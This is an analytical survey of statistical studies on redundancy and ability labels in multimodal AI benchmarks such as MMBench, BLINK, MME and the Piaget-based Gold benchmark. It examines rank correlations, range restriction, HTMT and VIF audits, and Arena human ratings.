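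Narrow groups usually contain few models, however, which makes their correlations less certain. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.80. With 100, the interval is about 0.41 to 0.68. The real uncertainty is larger because models come in families and so aren't fully independent. Hardy and colleagues warn that a leaderboard's apparent structure is also skewed towards the largest families.

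## Rank correlations among benchmark tasks: the 2025 redundancy study

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, measured overlap in more than 20 multimodal benchmarks, using scores from over 100 models. The scores came from VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for running models on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues assume that tasks testing similar abilities will rank models in a similar order, and that tasks ranking models differently test relatively independent abilities. They concede that the first assumption may fail, because tasks that look alike can differ in their details. Tasks that test separate abilities can also rank models alike when developers improve both abilities at once.

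The study's main statistic is the Spearman rank correlation, which uses each model's rank on a task instead of its score. Even when the correlation is moderately high, a model's rank can differ considerably between two tasks. With 50 models and a rank correlation of 0.6, the difference is typically about 13 places.

Zhang and colleagues apply this statistic at three levels:

- *Between tasks.* A task's redundancy is its average rank correlation with every other task in the benchmark.
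- *Between questions.* They draw a random subset of a benchmark's questions, rank the models on it, and correlate that ranking with the one from all the questions. They repeat this 100 times for each subset size and average the results.
- *Between benchmarks.* A benchmark's redundancy is its average rank correlation with the other benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics.

A task's average correlation ignores the ability labels, so it provides limited evidence about them. In the made-up six-task example from the previous section, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.63 for each perception and memory task and 0.65 for each reasoning task, even though perception was fairly distinct from reasoning and memory was not. The average also counts correlation between two perception tasks as redundancy, although convergent validity requires tasks that measure the same ability to correlate. The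 correlations for individual pairs of tasks are more useful here.

### Which MMBench tasks overlap

The main case study is MMBench, whose designers, Liu and colleagues, class its tasks as perception or reasoning. Among the 50 models with the best overall scores, the perception task image emotion (judging the mood of a picture) overlapped strongly with the reasoning task social relation (judging how the people in a picture are related). Structured image-text understanding, a reasoning task that covers material such as charts and tables, overlapped with two other reasoning tasks, on physical properties and relations in nature, but also with two perception tasks, on text reading and spatial relationships.

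So some of the strongest overlaps are between perception tasks and reasoning tasks, possibly because they need the same skill. A model that can't read facial expressions, for example, will do badly at judging both moods and relationships.

The spatial relationship and nature relation tasks had the highest average correlations with other tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both being basic skills that many other tasks require. That may be right, but a task that measured general ability with little noise would also correlate highly with the others.

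Celebrity recognition stood apart from the other tasks on every statistic in the study. The study describes it as a knowledge task among tasks that mostly measure perception, although MMBench classifies it as perception. As with landmarks, a model can name the person only if it learned the name in training. If perception and stored knowledge are separate abilities, we would expect roughly this pattern, and MMBench's perception label would cover both.

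Celebrity recognition's low correlation with other tasks is weak evidence of a separate knowledge ability, though. The task's scores could be noisy, or they could partly reflect policy, since developers train some models to decline to name people in photographs. A better test would check whether model rankings on several knowledge tasks, such as naming landmarks, artworks and celebrities, correlate more with each other than with rankings on tasks that need no names.

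The image topic and image scene tasks also had fairly weak rank correlations with other tasks, but their ordinary linear correlations were stronger. A ceiling effect could explain the difference, because when most models score near the maximum, their order can be close to random while a few low scorers still produce a high linear correlation.

### Why weak models' scores look more alike

Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of MMBench tasks correlated above 0.6, and nearly every task was more redundant than among the 50 strongest. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in SEED-Bench and in AI2D, a benchmark of questions about science diagrams.

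The 2025 redundancy study attributes the difference in correlations between weak and strong models to how models improve. Weak models lack basic abilities, so an improvement in one area tends to bring improvements everywhere. Strong models already have the basics, so their differences show up on harder tasks.

The contrast could also come from range restriction. As the previous section showed, the same tasks correlate less in a group of models that are close in general ability. The weak group probably ranges from models that barely beat guessing to fairly good ones, while the strong models have similar scores near the top. Choosing the groups by overall MMBench score adds to this effect, because among models with similar totals, a model that does better on one task must do worse on others.

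The study's own results give some support to this second explanation, because ranking the weak models reliably took fewer questions than ranking the strong ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found, for text benchmarks, that small subsets agree better with the full benchmark when models' scores are further apart. The weak models' scores were therefore probably more spread out, which would raise the correlations between tasks even if the models' abilities were no more closely linked.

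To tell the explanations apart, researchers could measure general ability on other benchmarks and choose weak and strong groups with the same spread of ability. They would also need to correct for noise, for example by checking how well scores on two halves of each task agree. If tasks still correlated more strongly among the weak models, range restriction could not fully explain the difference.

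A second test would fit a line predicting each task's score from general ability and measure how far models' scores fall from it. Narrowing the range of general ability leaves these deviations about the same size, whereas Zhang and colleagues' explanation implies larger deviations among strong models. The tasks would have to be hard enough to keep scores well below 100%, because deviations shrink near that limit.

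Redundancy among text benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured it using effective dimensionality, which is 1 if all benchmarks rank models identically and equals the number of benchmarks if they are uncorrelated. For 12 text benchmarks, it was 2.11 across all the models and 4.80 across the better half. This matches the multimodal result, but both explanations predict it, because selecting the better half necessarily narrows the range of model performance.

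Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, instead sorted 4,576 language models by overall score and calculated the effective dimensionality of their scores on six benchmarks, 500 neighbouring models at a time. Effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The weakest models' scores on different benchmarks were therefore among the least correlated, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues found. Many of these models may have been guessing on some benchmarks, which would lower the correlations.

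Sha and Zhao found that the decline persisted after they rescaled every benchmark to the same variance within each group. They conclude that it reflects a real change in how scores relate rather than a loss of spread. But rescaling doesn't alter correlations, so it can't correct for range restriction, and groups of 500 models may differ in how widely their abilities vary. Their check on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was more informative. Effective dimensionality on that benchmark fell as AI agents improved, but the trend disappeared among the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed roughly constant, so the apparent change in abilities was at least partly a ceiling effect.

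The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a story-reasoning benchmark correlated at −0.64 in one set of 188 models, but at about 0.50 across all 4,576 models.

Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that their results depend on which models are included. They also advise benchmark designers to leave out models that do poorly at everything. If range restriction causes much of the contrast, following this advice will make the labels look more distinct even though the tasks haven't changed. The advice is still reasonable for someone who only wants to compare strong models, provided they don't apply the result to models in general.

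### How many questions a ranking needs

Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that about half the questions were usually enough to produce a ranking that had a 0.95 correlation with the full ranking. But ranking the top 50 models on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, took nearly 80% of its questions.

The threshold of 0.95 is less strict than it looks, partly because the sampled questions are also part of the full benchmark. If a random half of the questions correlates at 0.95 with the whole, the two separate halves correlate with each other at only about 0.81. Among 50 models, a rank correlation of 0.95 also means that a model's two ranks typically differ by four or five places, which matters when choosing among the top models.

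Predicting exact scores took over 90% of the questions. The criterion here was an R² of 0.95, meaning that the subset accounts for 95% of the variance in full scores, which requires a correlation of at least 0.97. Scores also need more questions than ranks because a random subset that happens to be harder than average lowers every model's score by a similar amount. The predicted scores are then wrong, but the models stay in the same order.

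Even if 100 questions test the same ability, the later ones reduce the noise in its score, which redundant tasks may not do. This matters most for separate ability scores, because each uses only a fraction of the benchmark's questions. For a model with 70% accuracy, cutting the questions for one ability from 125 to about 62 raises the typical error in that score from about 4 percentage points to about 6. A subset could preserve the overall ranking well and still be too small to show whether perception and reasoning scores rank models differently.

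Choosing questions carefully reduces the number needed for an overall ranking much further. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) gave up to 24 models questions from MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench, with the image, the text, both or neither. They used the answers to estimate how far each question requires combining image and text. To make selection harder, they added faulty questions with swapped images or texts until these made up half the total. Selecting 10% of the questions from this mixed set nearly reproduced the models' original ranking.

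This suggests that much of a benchmark is unnecessary for an overall ranking, and that some of it is counterproductive. Uebayashi and colleagues point out that many questions can be answered from the image alone or the text alone. Such questions may produce similar rankings to the rest of the benchmark without testing what they are supposed to test.

### Why MathVista disagreed with other mathematics benchmarks

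Zhang and colleagues used 37 models to compare four tests of mathematics with images: MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath. The correlations were weaker than one might expect from tests of the same subject. MathVista correlated least with the others, while MathVerse and MathVision correlated most.

The study's opening assumption implies that MathVista measures a relatively independent ability. Zhang and colleagues found that 30–40% of its questions fell outside ordinary mathematics, including general questions about pictures and questions about reading scientific figures, charts and tables. When they removed the general picture questions, MathVista's correlations with the other three benchmarks rose significantly. They then removed questions labelled as mathematical that came from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the correlations rose again.

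Removing questions usually makes a score noisier and so lowers its correlations, so the rise is good evidence that the removed questions measured something else. A stronger test would compare the rise with the effect of removing the same number of MathVista questions at random, because Zhang and colleagues chose what to remove after seeing that the benchmark was an outlier.

MathVista's low correlation thus came largely from mixing mathematics with other material under one label, so it is not evidence of a distinct mathematical ability. The same could be true of any task that correlates weakly with the others. Before concluding that such a task measures a separate ability, researchers need to know what its questions test and show that it correlates with other tasks that test the same ability.

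Visual mathematics benchmarks might agree closely because they largely measure reasoning that needs no picture. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports that several text-only benchmarks, including one of science and mathematics questions and one on formal fallacies, correlate very highly with the visual mathematics benchmark DynaMath, above 0.9 in the strongest case. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a benchmark meant to represent a field correlate highly with others in that field. If most existing benchmarks depended too little on their images, this rule would count against a new one that corrected the problem.

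### Newer models, with general ability removed

Some later studies separate overlap due to general ability from overlap between particular tasks. For *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected scores on 12 benchmarks of visual and spatial skills for 51 models released between 2024 and 2026. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487. They then estimated general ability from nine other benchmarks, subtracted what it predicted from each score, and correlated the remainders. The average size of the correlations fell to 0.250, and the number of benchmark pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6.

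| Benchmarks | Correlation | With general ability removed |
|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) and CV-Bench (depth and counting) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench (both pointing to a location) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA (reasoning and planning for robots) and MindCube (combining several views of a scene) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about video) and BLINK (visual perception) | 0.00 | −0.36 |

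ERQA is a fairly good example of a reasoning benchmark, and CV-Bench is a fairly good example of a perception benchmark. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, their correlation of 0.73 would suggest they are similar, but most of it disappears once general ability is removed. ERQA and MindCube have a lower correlation, which barely changes after the same adjustment. The size of a raw correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether two tasks share a specific ability. The overlap between image emotion and social relation in MMBench would need the same check.

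Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that the two pointing benchmarks duplicate each other because they measure the same specific ability. But they are also the only two of the 12 benchmarks that ask for image coordinates, while the other ten are multiple choice. Some of their agreement may come from this shared answer format (method variance), which subtracting general ability wouldn't remove.

They also warn that a benchmark can be hard to predict from others because it is noisy. The other benchmarks explained only 32% of the variance in RealWorldQA, the least predictable of the 12. In the 2025 study, RealWorldQA also needed nearly 80% of its questions to produce a stable ranking. Noise would explain both results, so RealWorldQA may be less distinct from the other benchmarks than it appears.

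The drop in correlation was larger for document tasks. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models on 13 tasks, such as transcribing a page, summarising it and answering questions about its tables. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 when they controlled for overall model quality. Tasks in the same family remained correlated. Among models of similar overall quality, those better at transcription tended to be worse at extracting meaning. This suggests something like a split between reading and understanding, though differences in how the tasks were scored may explain part of the pattern.

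The parts of other new benchmarks also overlap heavily, despite careful design. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) compared 18 models on a benchmark with four components. The average correlation was 0.66 across components and 0.69 within them, so the component labels explained little of how models differed. Three models made the top five on every component, but the order of lower-ranked models changed substantially. In MMBench, by contrast, the strong models' rankings varied most, though 18 models are too few to establish a general rule. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested 42 small models and reports a correlation of 0.95 between two of its seven measures, answering single questions and answering several at once. It explicitly makes no claim to "seven independent dimensions".

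## A structural equation audit of MMBench, BLINK and MME

Correlations between tasks show where a benchmark's tasks overlap, but they don't directly test its ability labels. Xiong and colleagues tested the labels of three heuristically grouped benchmarks, MMBench, BLINK and MME. The tests are in the first half of a paper, first posted in June 2025, that also introduces their Piaget-based benchmark. They took scores for about 190 models from VLMEvalKit, the toolkit that Zhang and colleagues also used.

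The audit fitted a three-level structural equation model to each benchmark. Task scores form the bottom level. Each ability dimension, such as fine-grained perception, is a weighted sum of task scores, and the dimensions together give an overall ability. The benchmark designers chose the dimensions, so the model tests whether their grouping of tasks fits the scores.

Xiong and colleagues also attached one measure from outside the benchmark to the top level, each model's score on Chatbot Arena. On this website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Xiong and colleagues regard human evaluation as the gold standard, and reason that a good benchmark's dimensions should together explain how highly people rate a model.

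### MMBench: tasks that agree too well

Most MMBench tasks had loadings above 0.85 on their own dimension, which means the dimension accounts for over 70% of the variance in each of these tasks' scores. PLS-SEM inflates such loadings, but scores on MMBench tasks clearly correlate with scores on other tasks in the same dimension.

Some tasks overlap so much with others that they add little information. Image scene (recognising what kind of place a picture shows) had a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 13.96, which means that other tasks predict 93% of the variance in its scores. Attribute recognition had a VIF of 6.12, so other tasks predict 84% of its variance. Both VIFs exceed the usual limit of 5.

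The "other tasks" here are only those in the same dimension. Xiong and colleagues define the VIF using a regression on the remaining tasks, which could mean all those in the benchmark, but their results rule this out. In MME, text reading is the only task in its dimension and has a VIF of exactly 1.000, even though its scores correlate with those of many other tasks. In every dimension with two tasks, both have the same VIF, as they must if the regression predicts each from the other alone.

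The 93% therefore means that the image scene task is redundant with other tasks that have the same label. This is a reason to drop the task to save money, but it is not evidence that the labels overlap.

The result for image scene also seems to conflict with the fairly weak rank correlations that Zhang and colleagues found for it. But the VIF is a linear statistic, and a ceiling effect could again explain the difference. The 93% may therefore be a poor measure of redundancy among good models.

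HTMT (the heterotrait-monotrait ratio) measures overlap between labels. MMBench's highest value is about 1.08, judging from a summary score that Xiong and colleagues calculate from it. For at least one pair of labels, tasks therefore correlate more strongly across the two labels than within them, so the scores alone give no reason to sort the tasks that way.

### BLINK: tasks that hardly agree

In BLINK, by contrast, no task was very predictable from the others at its level, but several had low loadings. The highest VIF was 3.09, for judging whether two pictures share an art style. The loading was 0.686 for counting and 0.354 for the "IQ test", a set of visual puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. A loading of 0.354 means that the puzzles share only about 13% of their variance with the dimension they are supposed to help measure.

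The puzzles may have a low loading because they require an ability that the other tasks don't. They could also be so hard that most models guess, in which case differences in score are mostly noise. The loading alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and widespread guessing would be a reason to write easier puzzles rather than create a new ability label. Checking how many models score reliably above chance would be a good start.

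The HTMT between BLINK's middle and high levels was 1.21. The average loading in BLINK is 0.715, which suggests that two tasks at the same level typically correlate at roughly 0.4. With an HTMT of 1.21, a middle-level task and a high-level task would then typically correlate at nearly 0.5. So the levels don't group together tasks on which the same models do well.

BLINK's tasks overlap as little within a level as they do between levels. Many of the tasks may measure distinct abilities, more than BLINK's three labels suggest, or the low overlap may just reflect noise. Either way, the overlap gives no reason to treat the middle and high levels as two separate abilities.

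### MME: partial support for perception and cognition

MME gave the best evidence for a heuristic grouping. Xiong and colleagues divided its 14 tasks into four dimensions:

- *Coarse perception:* whether an object is present, how many there are, where they are, and their colour.
- *Fine perception:* film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks.
- *Text reading:* one task.
- *Cognition:* commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code.

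These are the HTMT values:

| | Coarse perception | Fine perception | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine perception | 0.910 | | |
| Text reading | 0.491 | 0.444 | |
| Cognition | 0.725 | 0.690 | 0.627 |

Coarse and fine perception come out just above the 0.90 limit, so the scores give little reason to treat them as two abilities. Cognition paired with either one falls well below even the strict limit of 0.85. The two kinds of perception therefore belong together and cognition is partly separate, which is roughly what Fu and colleagues assumed in 2023 when they split MME into perception and cognition. Every MME question is yes-or-no, so differences in answer format can't explain the separation between cognition and perception.

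The closeness of coarse and fine perception is also evidence about memory. Fine perception includes naming landmarks, artworks and celebrities, which draws on stored knowledge. If stored knowledge were a clearly separate ability across these models, we would expect the naming tasks to diverge from counting objects or judging colours, but they diverge only slightly. This counts against a "memory" label based on the landmark and artwork tasks, although fine perception also includes posters and scenes, which could hide a difference.

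Fu and colleagues counted text reading as perception, but it is closer to cognition (0.627) than to either kind of perception (0.491 and 0.444). This is probably because three of MME's four cognition tasks (arithmetic, code and translation) show their questions as pictures of text, which a model has to read before it can answer, while most perception tasks use photographs. The apparent split between perception and cognition may partly reflect the difference between recognising things in photographs and handling text.

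Difficulty could also have produced some of the gap. On coarse perception, the best model is only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the worst is 4.6 below it. On cognition, the best is 2.0 above and the worst 3.0 below. The perception scores are bunched near the top with a long tail of low scores, while the cognition scores are spread fairly evenly. MME's perception scores therefore mainly separate weak models from adequate ones, whereas its cognition scores also separate adequate models from good ones. A ceiling like this lowers correlations even between tasks that measure the same thing, as the earlier example of six imaginary models showed. The few very weak models would also help explain why coarse and fine perception agree so well, since they fail at both.

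A fair test would use harder photographs and reasoning problems that don't require reading. If cognition still had an HTMT of around 0.7 with perception, the case for two abilities would be much stronger. For now, the MME results support the claim that perception and cognition scores partly separate across models, but they don't show why.

### How much the HTMT values could move

Xiong and colleagues report the HTMT values without error bars, which matters most near the limits. With 190 independent models, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.63. An HTMT value combines several such correlations, so the difference between 0.91 and a limit of 0.90 is too small to mean much. In BLINK, the gap between a typical correlation of 0.4 within a level and 0.5 across levels is also about the size of the sampling error in one correlation. The HTMT of 1.21 is good evidence that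 the two levels aren't clearly distinct, but it may not be evidence that the true ratio is above 1.

The models aren't independent, either. Of the ten models that Xiong and colleagues compare in detail elsewhere in the paper, nine come from three families: four sizes of InternVL3, three of Qwen2.5-VL and two of Gemma 3. If the 190 models held only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval around 0.54 would run from about 0.31 to 0.71. The gap in MME between 0.725 and 0.91 looks large enough to remain despite some of this extra uncertainty, but to be confident, one would want to resample whole families, as Desai and colleagues did for text benchmarks.

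Each dimension also has few tasks, so changing a single task can move an HTMT value a lot. MME's dimensions contain four, five, one and four tasks, and MMBench's twenty narrow abilities fall into six groups, an average of just over three per group. A dimension with only one task automatically passes every check of internal agreement, as text reading does with a loading of 1.000. The HTMT calculation also assumes that a lone task measures its ability perfectly, so text reading may be closer to the other dimensions than its HTMT values suggest.

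### Pruning the redundant tasks

Xiong and colleagues then asked whether a benchmark could do without its redundant or weak tasks. Their pruning rule is to remove every task with a VIF above 5 or a loading below 0.75, refit the model, and repeat until all remaining tasks pass. On the first pass, the rule would remove image scene and attribute recognition from MMBench, and the IQ test and counting from BLINK.

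These thresholds are an odd test for dimensions with few tasks. If a dimension has two equally weighted tasks, both loadings exceed 0.75 when the tasks correlate above 0.125, and both VIFs stay below 5 when they correlate below about 0.89. Almost any two tasks would therefore pass, including ones that are barely related. If the tasks correlate above about 0.89, both exceed the VIF limit, so the rule, applied literally, would remove both and leave the dimension empty.

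Dropping tasks with low loadings also fits badly with the model Xiong and colleagues use. They treat each ability as formative, or defined by its tasks, so removing counting changes what BLINK's dimension means. A low loading is a good reason to drop a task only in a reflective model, where the ability is assumed to cause the task scores.

The pruned benchmarks ranked models much as the full ones did. The two reported correlations were 0.91 and 0.93 for MMBench, and 0.84 and 0.85 for BLINK. BLINK's lower correlations are to be expected, because its tasks are harder to predict from one another. A correlation of 0.84 is fine for sorting good models from bad ones, but many closely ranked models will change places.

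The paper is also unclear about which models one part of the experiment covers. A figure refers to the middle 50 models, but the corresponding table refers to the bottom 50. This matters because the bottom group probably varies more in ability, and a wider spread of ability makes any two rankings agree more closely.

Preserving the ranking is weak evidence that the tasks measure separate abilities. The retained tasks are part of the full benchmark, which by itself raises the correlation. And if one general ability accounts for most of the differences between models, almost any reasonable selection of tasks will reproduce the overall order. The result would support the pruning rule only if the rule did better than removing the same number of tasks at random. The experiment also compares agreement with human ratings before and after pruning, but this too concerns the overall score, so a benchmark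 whose tasks all measured a single ability could easily pass both tests.

### Why pruning made two MMBench dimensions harder to separate

After pruning, two MMBench dimensions were less distinct, with the HTMT between them rising from 1.03 to 1.20. In pruned BLINK, the values ranged from 0.98 to 1.12, so all of them still exceeded the 0.90 limit.

Neither threshold involves the correlations between dimensions. Dropping a task for a high VIF removes one of the strongest correlations within a label, which lowers the denominator of HTMT. HTMT then rises unless its numerator falls by at least the same proportion.

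A made-up example has two dimensions with three tasks each. In the first dimension, two tasks are near duplicates that correlate at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.70 with the third. In the second, all three tasks correlate at 0.75 with one another. Any two tasks from different dimensions correlate at 0.72.

| | Average within first dimension | Average within second dimension | Across dimensions | HTMT |
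|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| One duplicate removed | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The duplicates have VIFs of about 10, so removing one of them is sensible if the aim is a shorter test. But the first dimension had looked slightly distinct mainly because it contained two nearly identical tasks. With one of them removed, the remaining tasks correlate about as strongly with those in the other dimension as with each other. If something similar happened in MMBench and the correlations across the two dimensions stayed the same, the typical correlation within them must have fallen by about 14%.

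So the rise from 1.03 to 1.20 doesn't necessarily mean that pruning damaged MMBench. The lower figure may have made its labels look more distinct than they were. Removing tasks for low loadings lowers HTMT, because the remaining tasks correlate more strongly with others under the same label. This may be why BLINK's highest HTMT fell from 1.21 to 1.12, since its tasks have low loadings rather than high VIFs.

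To make the abilities more separate, benchmark designers would have to lower the correlations between tasks with different labels. They could remove tasks that correlate strongly with another dimension, or move them to that dimension if the tasks require the ability it is meant to measure. They would also need to check the new grouping on models they hadn't used to choose it. Alternatively, they could merge the dimensions and report one score, which would be reasonable for BLINK's middle and high levels.

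### Is human preference a good standard for ability?

An outside measure is useful in principle because it can show that a benchmark is consistent but irrelevant. Researchers usually require a formative model's score to correlate at about 0.71 or more with an independent measure of the same thing. BLINK's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.27.

But an Arena score may not measure the same thing as BLINK. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site turns votes on image chats into scores. A user uploads a picture, asks whatever they like and votes for one of two answers. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then gives each AI model a strength so that differences in strength best predict which model wins. A model one unit stronger than its opponent should win about 73% of the time.

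The votes are reasonably consistent. Four doctoral students judged a sample of the same contests, and the scores calculated from their judgements correlated at 0.88 with those from the public's votes. On 100 contests, agreement between users and experts was 0.72 excluding ties, nearly as high as the 0.77 among the experts.

Arena votes also reflect style, however. Chou and colleagues estimated how much a longer answer helps a model win, and found the largest effects where a question has no single right answer. The coefficient was 0.46 for describing a picture and 0.36 for creative writing, but 0.19 for homework problems. They attribute the high ranking of InternVL2, the best-rated open model in their data, largely to its response style. Describing a picture is one of the most direct uses of perception, so a benchmark with short, checkable answers could measure perception well and still rank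 models differently from Arena votes, because longer answers don't earn higher scores on it.

Human votes also depend on what people ask. Chou and colleagues found that a majority of the questions in their chats required reading text in the picture, and that many were homework or diagram problems. People rarely ask a chatbot which of two marked points is closer to the camera, as BLINK does. BLINK's correlation of 0.27 might therefore reflect an ability that ordinary chats rarely require, or it might reflect noisy tasks. In either case, human votes are unsuitable for testing whether BLINK measures vision.

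MME has a similar pattern. Xiong and colleagues also report HTMT values between MME's overall ability and its four dimensions: 0.542 for cognition, 0.499 for text reading, 0.357 for coarse perception and 0.317 for fine perception. These values would be much higher if MME's own tasks were the indicators of overall ability, so the Arena score is probably the only direct indicator of it. If so, the values measure how closely each dimension tracks human votes, and cognition and text reading track them most closely.

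This slightly strengthens the case for separating cognition from perception, because the two groups of tasks correlate differently with the same outside measure. But the ceiling on MME's perception tasks would also weaken their correlation with any measure that distinguishes between good models.

The Arena score also influences the loadings if it is the only direct indicator of overall ability. PLS-SEM then gives more weight to tasks that help predict human votes. The IQ test could have a low loading in BLINK partly because voters don't reward skill at visual puzzles. A pruning rule based on these loadings would tend to keep the tasks that match voters' preferences. HTMT and VIF don't have this problem, because they depend only on the correlations among task scores.

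Many of the 190 models in the audit, especially older and smaller ones, probably never had enough image votes in the Arena for a reliable score. The votes that Chou and colleagues released covered 17 models, and their wider collection of chats covered 45, though the Arena has added models since. A correlation with human ratings would therefore have to leave out some of the audited models or rely on estimated ratings for them.

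A single overall score can't show whether abilities are separate. Votes on particular kinds of question would be more useful. Chou and colleagues rank models separately for categories such as captioning, identifying objects and people, and homework. Some models' positions change a lot between categories. InternVL, for example, ranks higher for captioning and lower for homework. If a benchmark's labels are right, its perception scores should predict votes on identification questions better than its reasoning scores do, while its reasoning scores should be the better predictor of votes on homework. Researchers would first have to adjust the votes for answer length and style, and they would need many more than 17 models.

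## The Gold benchmark: regrouping tasks by Piaget's stages

Xiong and colleagues blame the overlaps they found in MMBench, BLINK and MME on heuristic grouping, in which designers sort tasks by judgement. They argue that this produces categories with vague, overlapping definitions, so it's hard to tell from a low score what a model lacks. They propose a theory-driven alternative called Gold, which takes all its questions from existing benchmarks and regroups them according to Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops.

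### From four stages to three layers

Piaget divided childhood into four stages, and *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives approximate ages for each. In the sensorimotor stage, up to age two, infants learn that a ball still exists when a cloth covers it. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children begin to use symbols for things. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to twelve, they work out that cutting a stone in half leaves the total mass unchanged. In the formal operational stage, from twelve, they can reason from hypotheses.

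Xiong and colleagues turn these four stages into three layers of ability:

| Layer | Piaget's stage | What the layer should test | Tasks in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensorimotor | Recognising objects and their attributes, matching words to places in the image | Colour, counting, text reading |
| Memory | Preoperational | Using symbols, keeping track of long contexts, understanding metaphor, recalling situations | Artworks, landmarks, medical knowledge |
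| Reasoning | Concrete and formal operational | Causal inference, mathematics, problems with several steps | Five academic subjects, including electronics, mathematics and economics |

The Gold benchmark started with 85 tasks from four benchmarks, each assigned to a layer by hand. Piaget's theory supplied the layers, but the assignments still depend heavily on judgement, such as the decision to put landmark recognition under memory.

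They then removed tasks using the same rule as for MMBench and BLINK, which allowed no VIF above 5 and no loading below 0.75. The paper says that 12 tasks remained, but its results table lists only 11: three under perception, three under memory and five under reasoning.

### How Gold does on the statistical checks

The highest HTMT in Gold is 0.86, between memory and perception, which is below the lenient limit of 0.90 but just above the strict limit of 0.85. Reasoning is at least as distinct from each of the other layers as memory and perception are from each other. The typical error in the predicted correlations (SRMR) is 0.087, slightly above the customary limit of 0.08.

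The evidence that the memory tasks agree with one another is harder to read, because the paper exists in two versions with different numbers. The average variance extracted (AVE) for memory is 0.607 in the version from June 2025 and 0.707 in the revision from that November, while the other figures are the same. Memory's composite reliability is 0.823 in both. For three tasks with equal loadings, the two statistics are related by

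composite reliability = 3 × AVE/(1 + 2 × AVE)

The AVE of 0.707 looks like a misprint for 0.607, which gives exactly the reported 0.823. An AVE of 0.707 would give 0.879, and unequal loadings would not lower that below about 0.86.

Either number passes the usual minimum of 0.50, but PLS-SEM inflates AVE. For three equally weighted tasks with an average correlation of r, its AVE is (1 + 2r)/3, so an AVE of 0.607 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.41 between the memory tasks. In a factor model, the AVE would be about 0.41, which is below the minimum. Cronbach's alpha would be about 0.68, just under its usual minimum of 0.70.

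An HTMT of 0.86 only weakly separates memory from perception, because the memory tasks correlate so weakly with one another. Gold's average loading is 0.833, and the memory tasks average about 0.78, so the other tasks must average about 0.85. If the perception tasks are typical of these, they correlate with one another at about 0.59. The HTMT then implies that a memory task correlates with a perception task at about 0.43. The landmark, artwork and medical knowledge tasks would therefore correlate about as strongly with the colour, counting and text-reading tasks as with one another.

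Xiong and colleagues could reply that the abilities in their benchmark are formative, meaning that the tasks define them, so the tasks needn't agree. In that case, as with the earlier benchmarks, none of these statistics can support the layers, and the case for "memory" depends on whether these three tasks are a sensible definition of it.

### Gold against the heuristic groupings

Xiong and colleagues compare Gold with seven existing benchmarks using three scores and their average. The first, the separation score, is 1/(2 × the highest HTMT between any two labels), so a higher score means the labels are better separated. The usual HTMT limits of 0.85 and 0.90 correspond to scores of 0.59 and 0.56. The second score is the average loading, and the third is based on the inverse of the typical VIF.

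| Benchmark | Separation | Highest HTMT implied | Average loading | Inverse VIF | Average of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench-2 | 0.605 | 0.83 | 0.871 | 0.081 | 0.519 |
| Gold | 0.579 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.557 | 0.656 |
| MME | 0.549 | 0.91 | 0.861 | 0.420 | 0.610 |
| Q-Bench | 0.513 | 0.97 | 0.926 | 0.246 | 0.562 |
| MMMU | 0.492 | 1.02 | 0.808 | 0.442 | 0.581 |
| MMBench | 0.465 | 1.08 | 0.920 | 0.252 | 0.546 |
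| BLINK | 0.414 | 1.21 | 0.715 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| MVBench | 0.094 | 5.32 | 0.584 | 0.522 | 0.400 |

Gold ranks second on separation, behind SEED-Bench-2, whose designers grouped its tasks by judgement. Gold and MME differ by 0.05 in HTMT, which is small given the uncertainty from using about 190 models that come from far fewer families. A heuristic grouping can therefore separate its labels as well as Gold does, although most heuristic groupings in the table do worse.

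MVBench, a benchmark of video understanding, has an implied HTMT of about 5.3. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the typical correlation within its labels must be below 0.19. For example, if tasks under two labels correlate at 0.30 across the labels and at 0.40 within one of them, the correlation within the other would have to be about 0.01. So at least one MVBench label probably covers tasks that are almost unrelated, or whose scores are mostly noise. Xiong and colleagues instead take the benchmark's low score to mean that its abilities are "highly entangled". When the ratio's denominator, the typical correlation within labels, is this close to zero, a small change in it moves the ratio a lot, so there is little point in ranking MVBench's result alongside the others.

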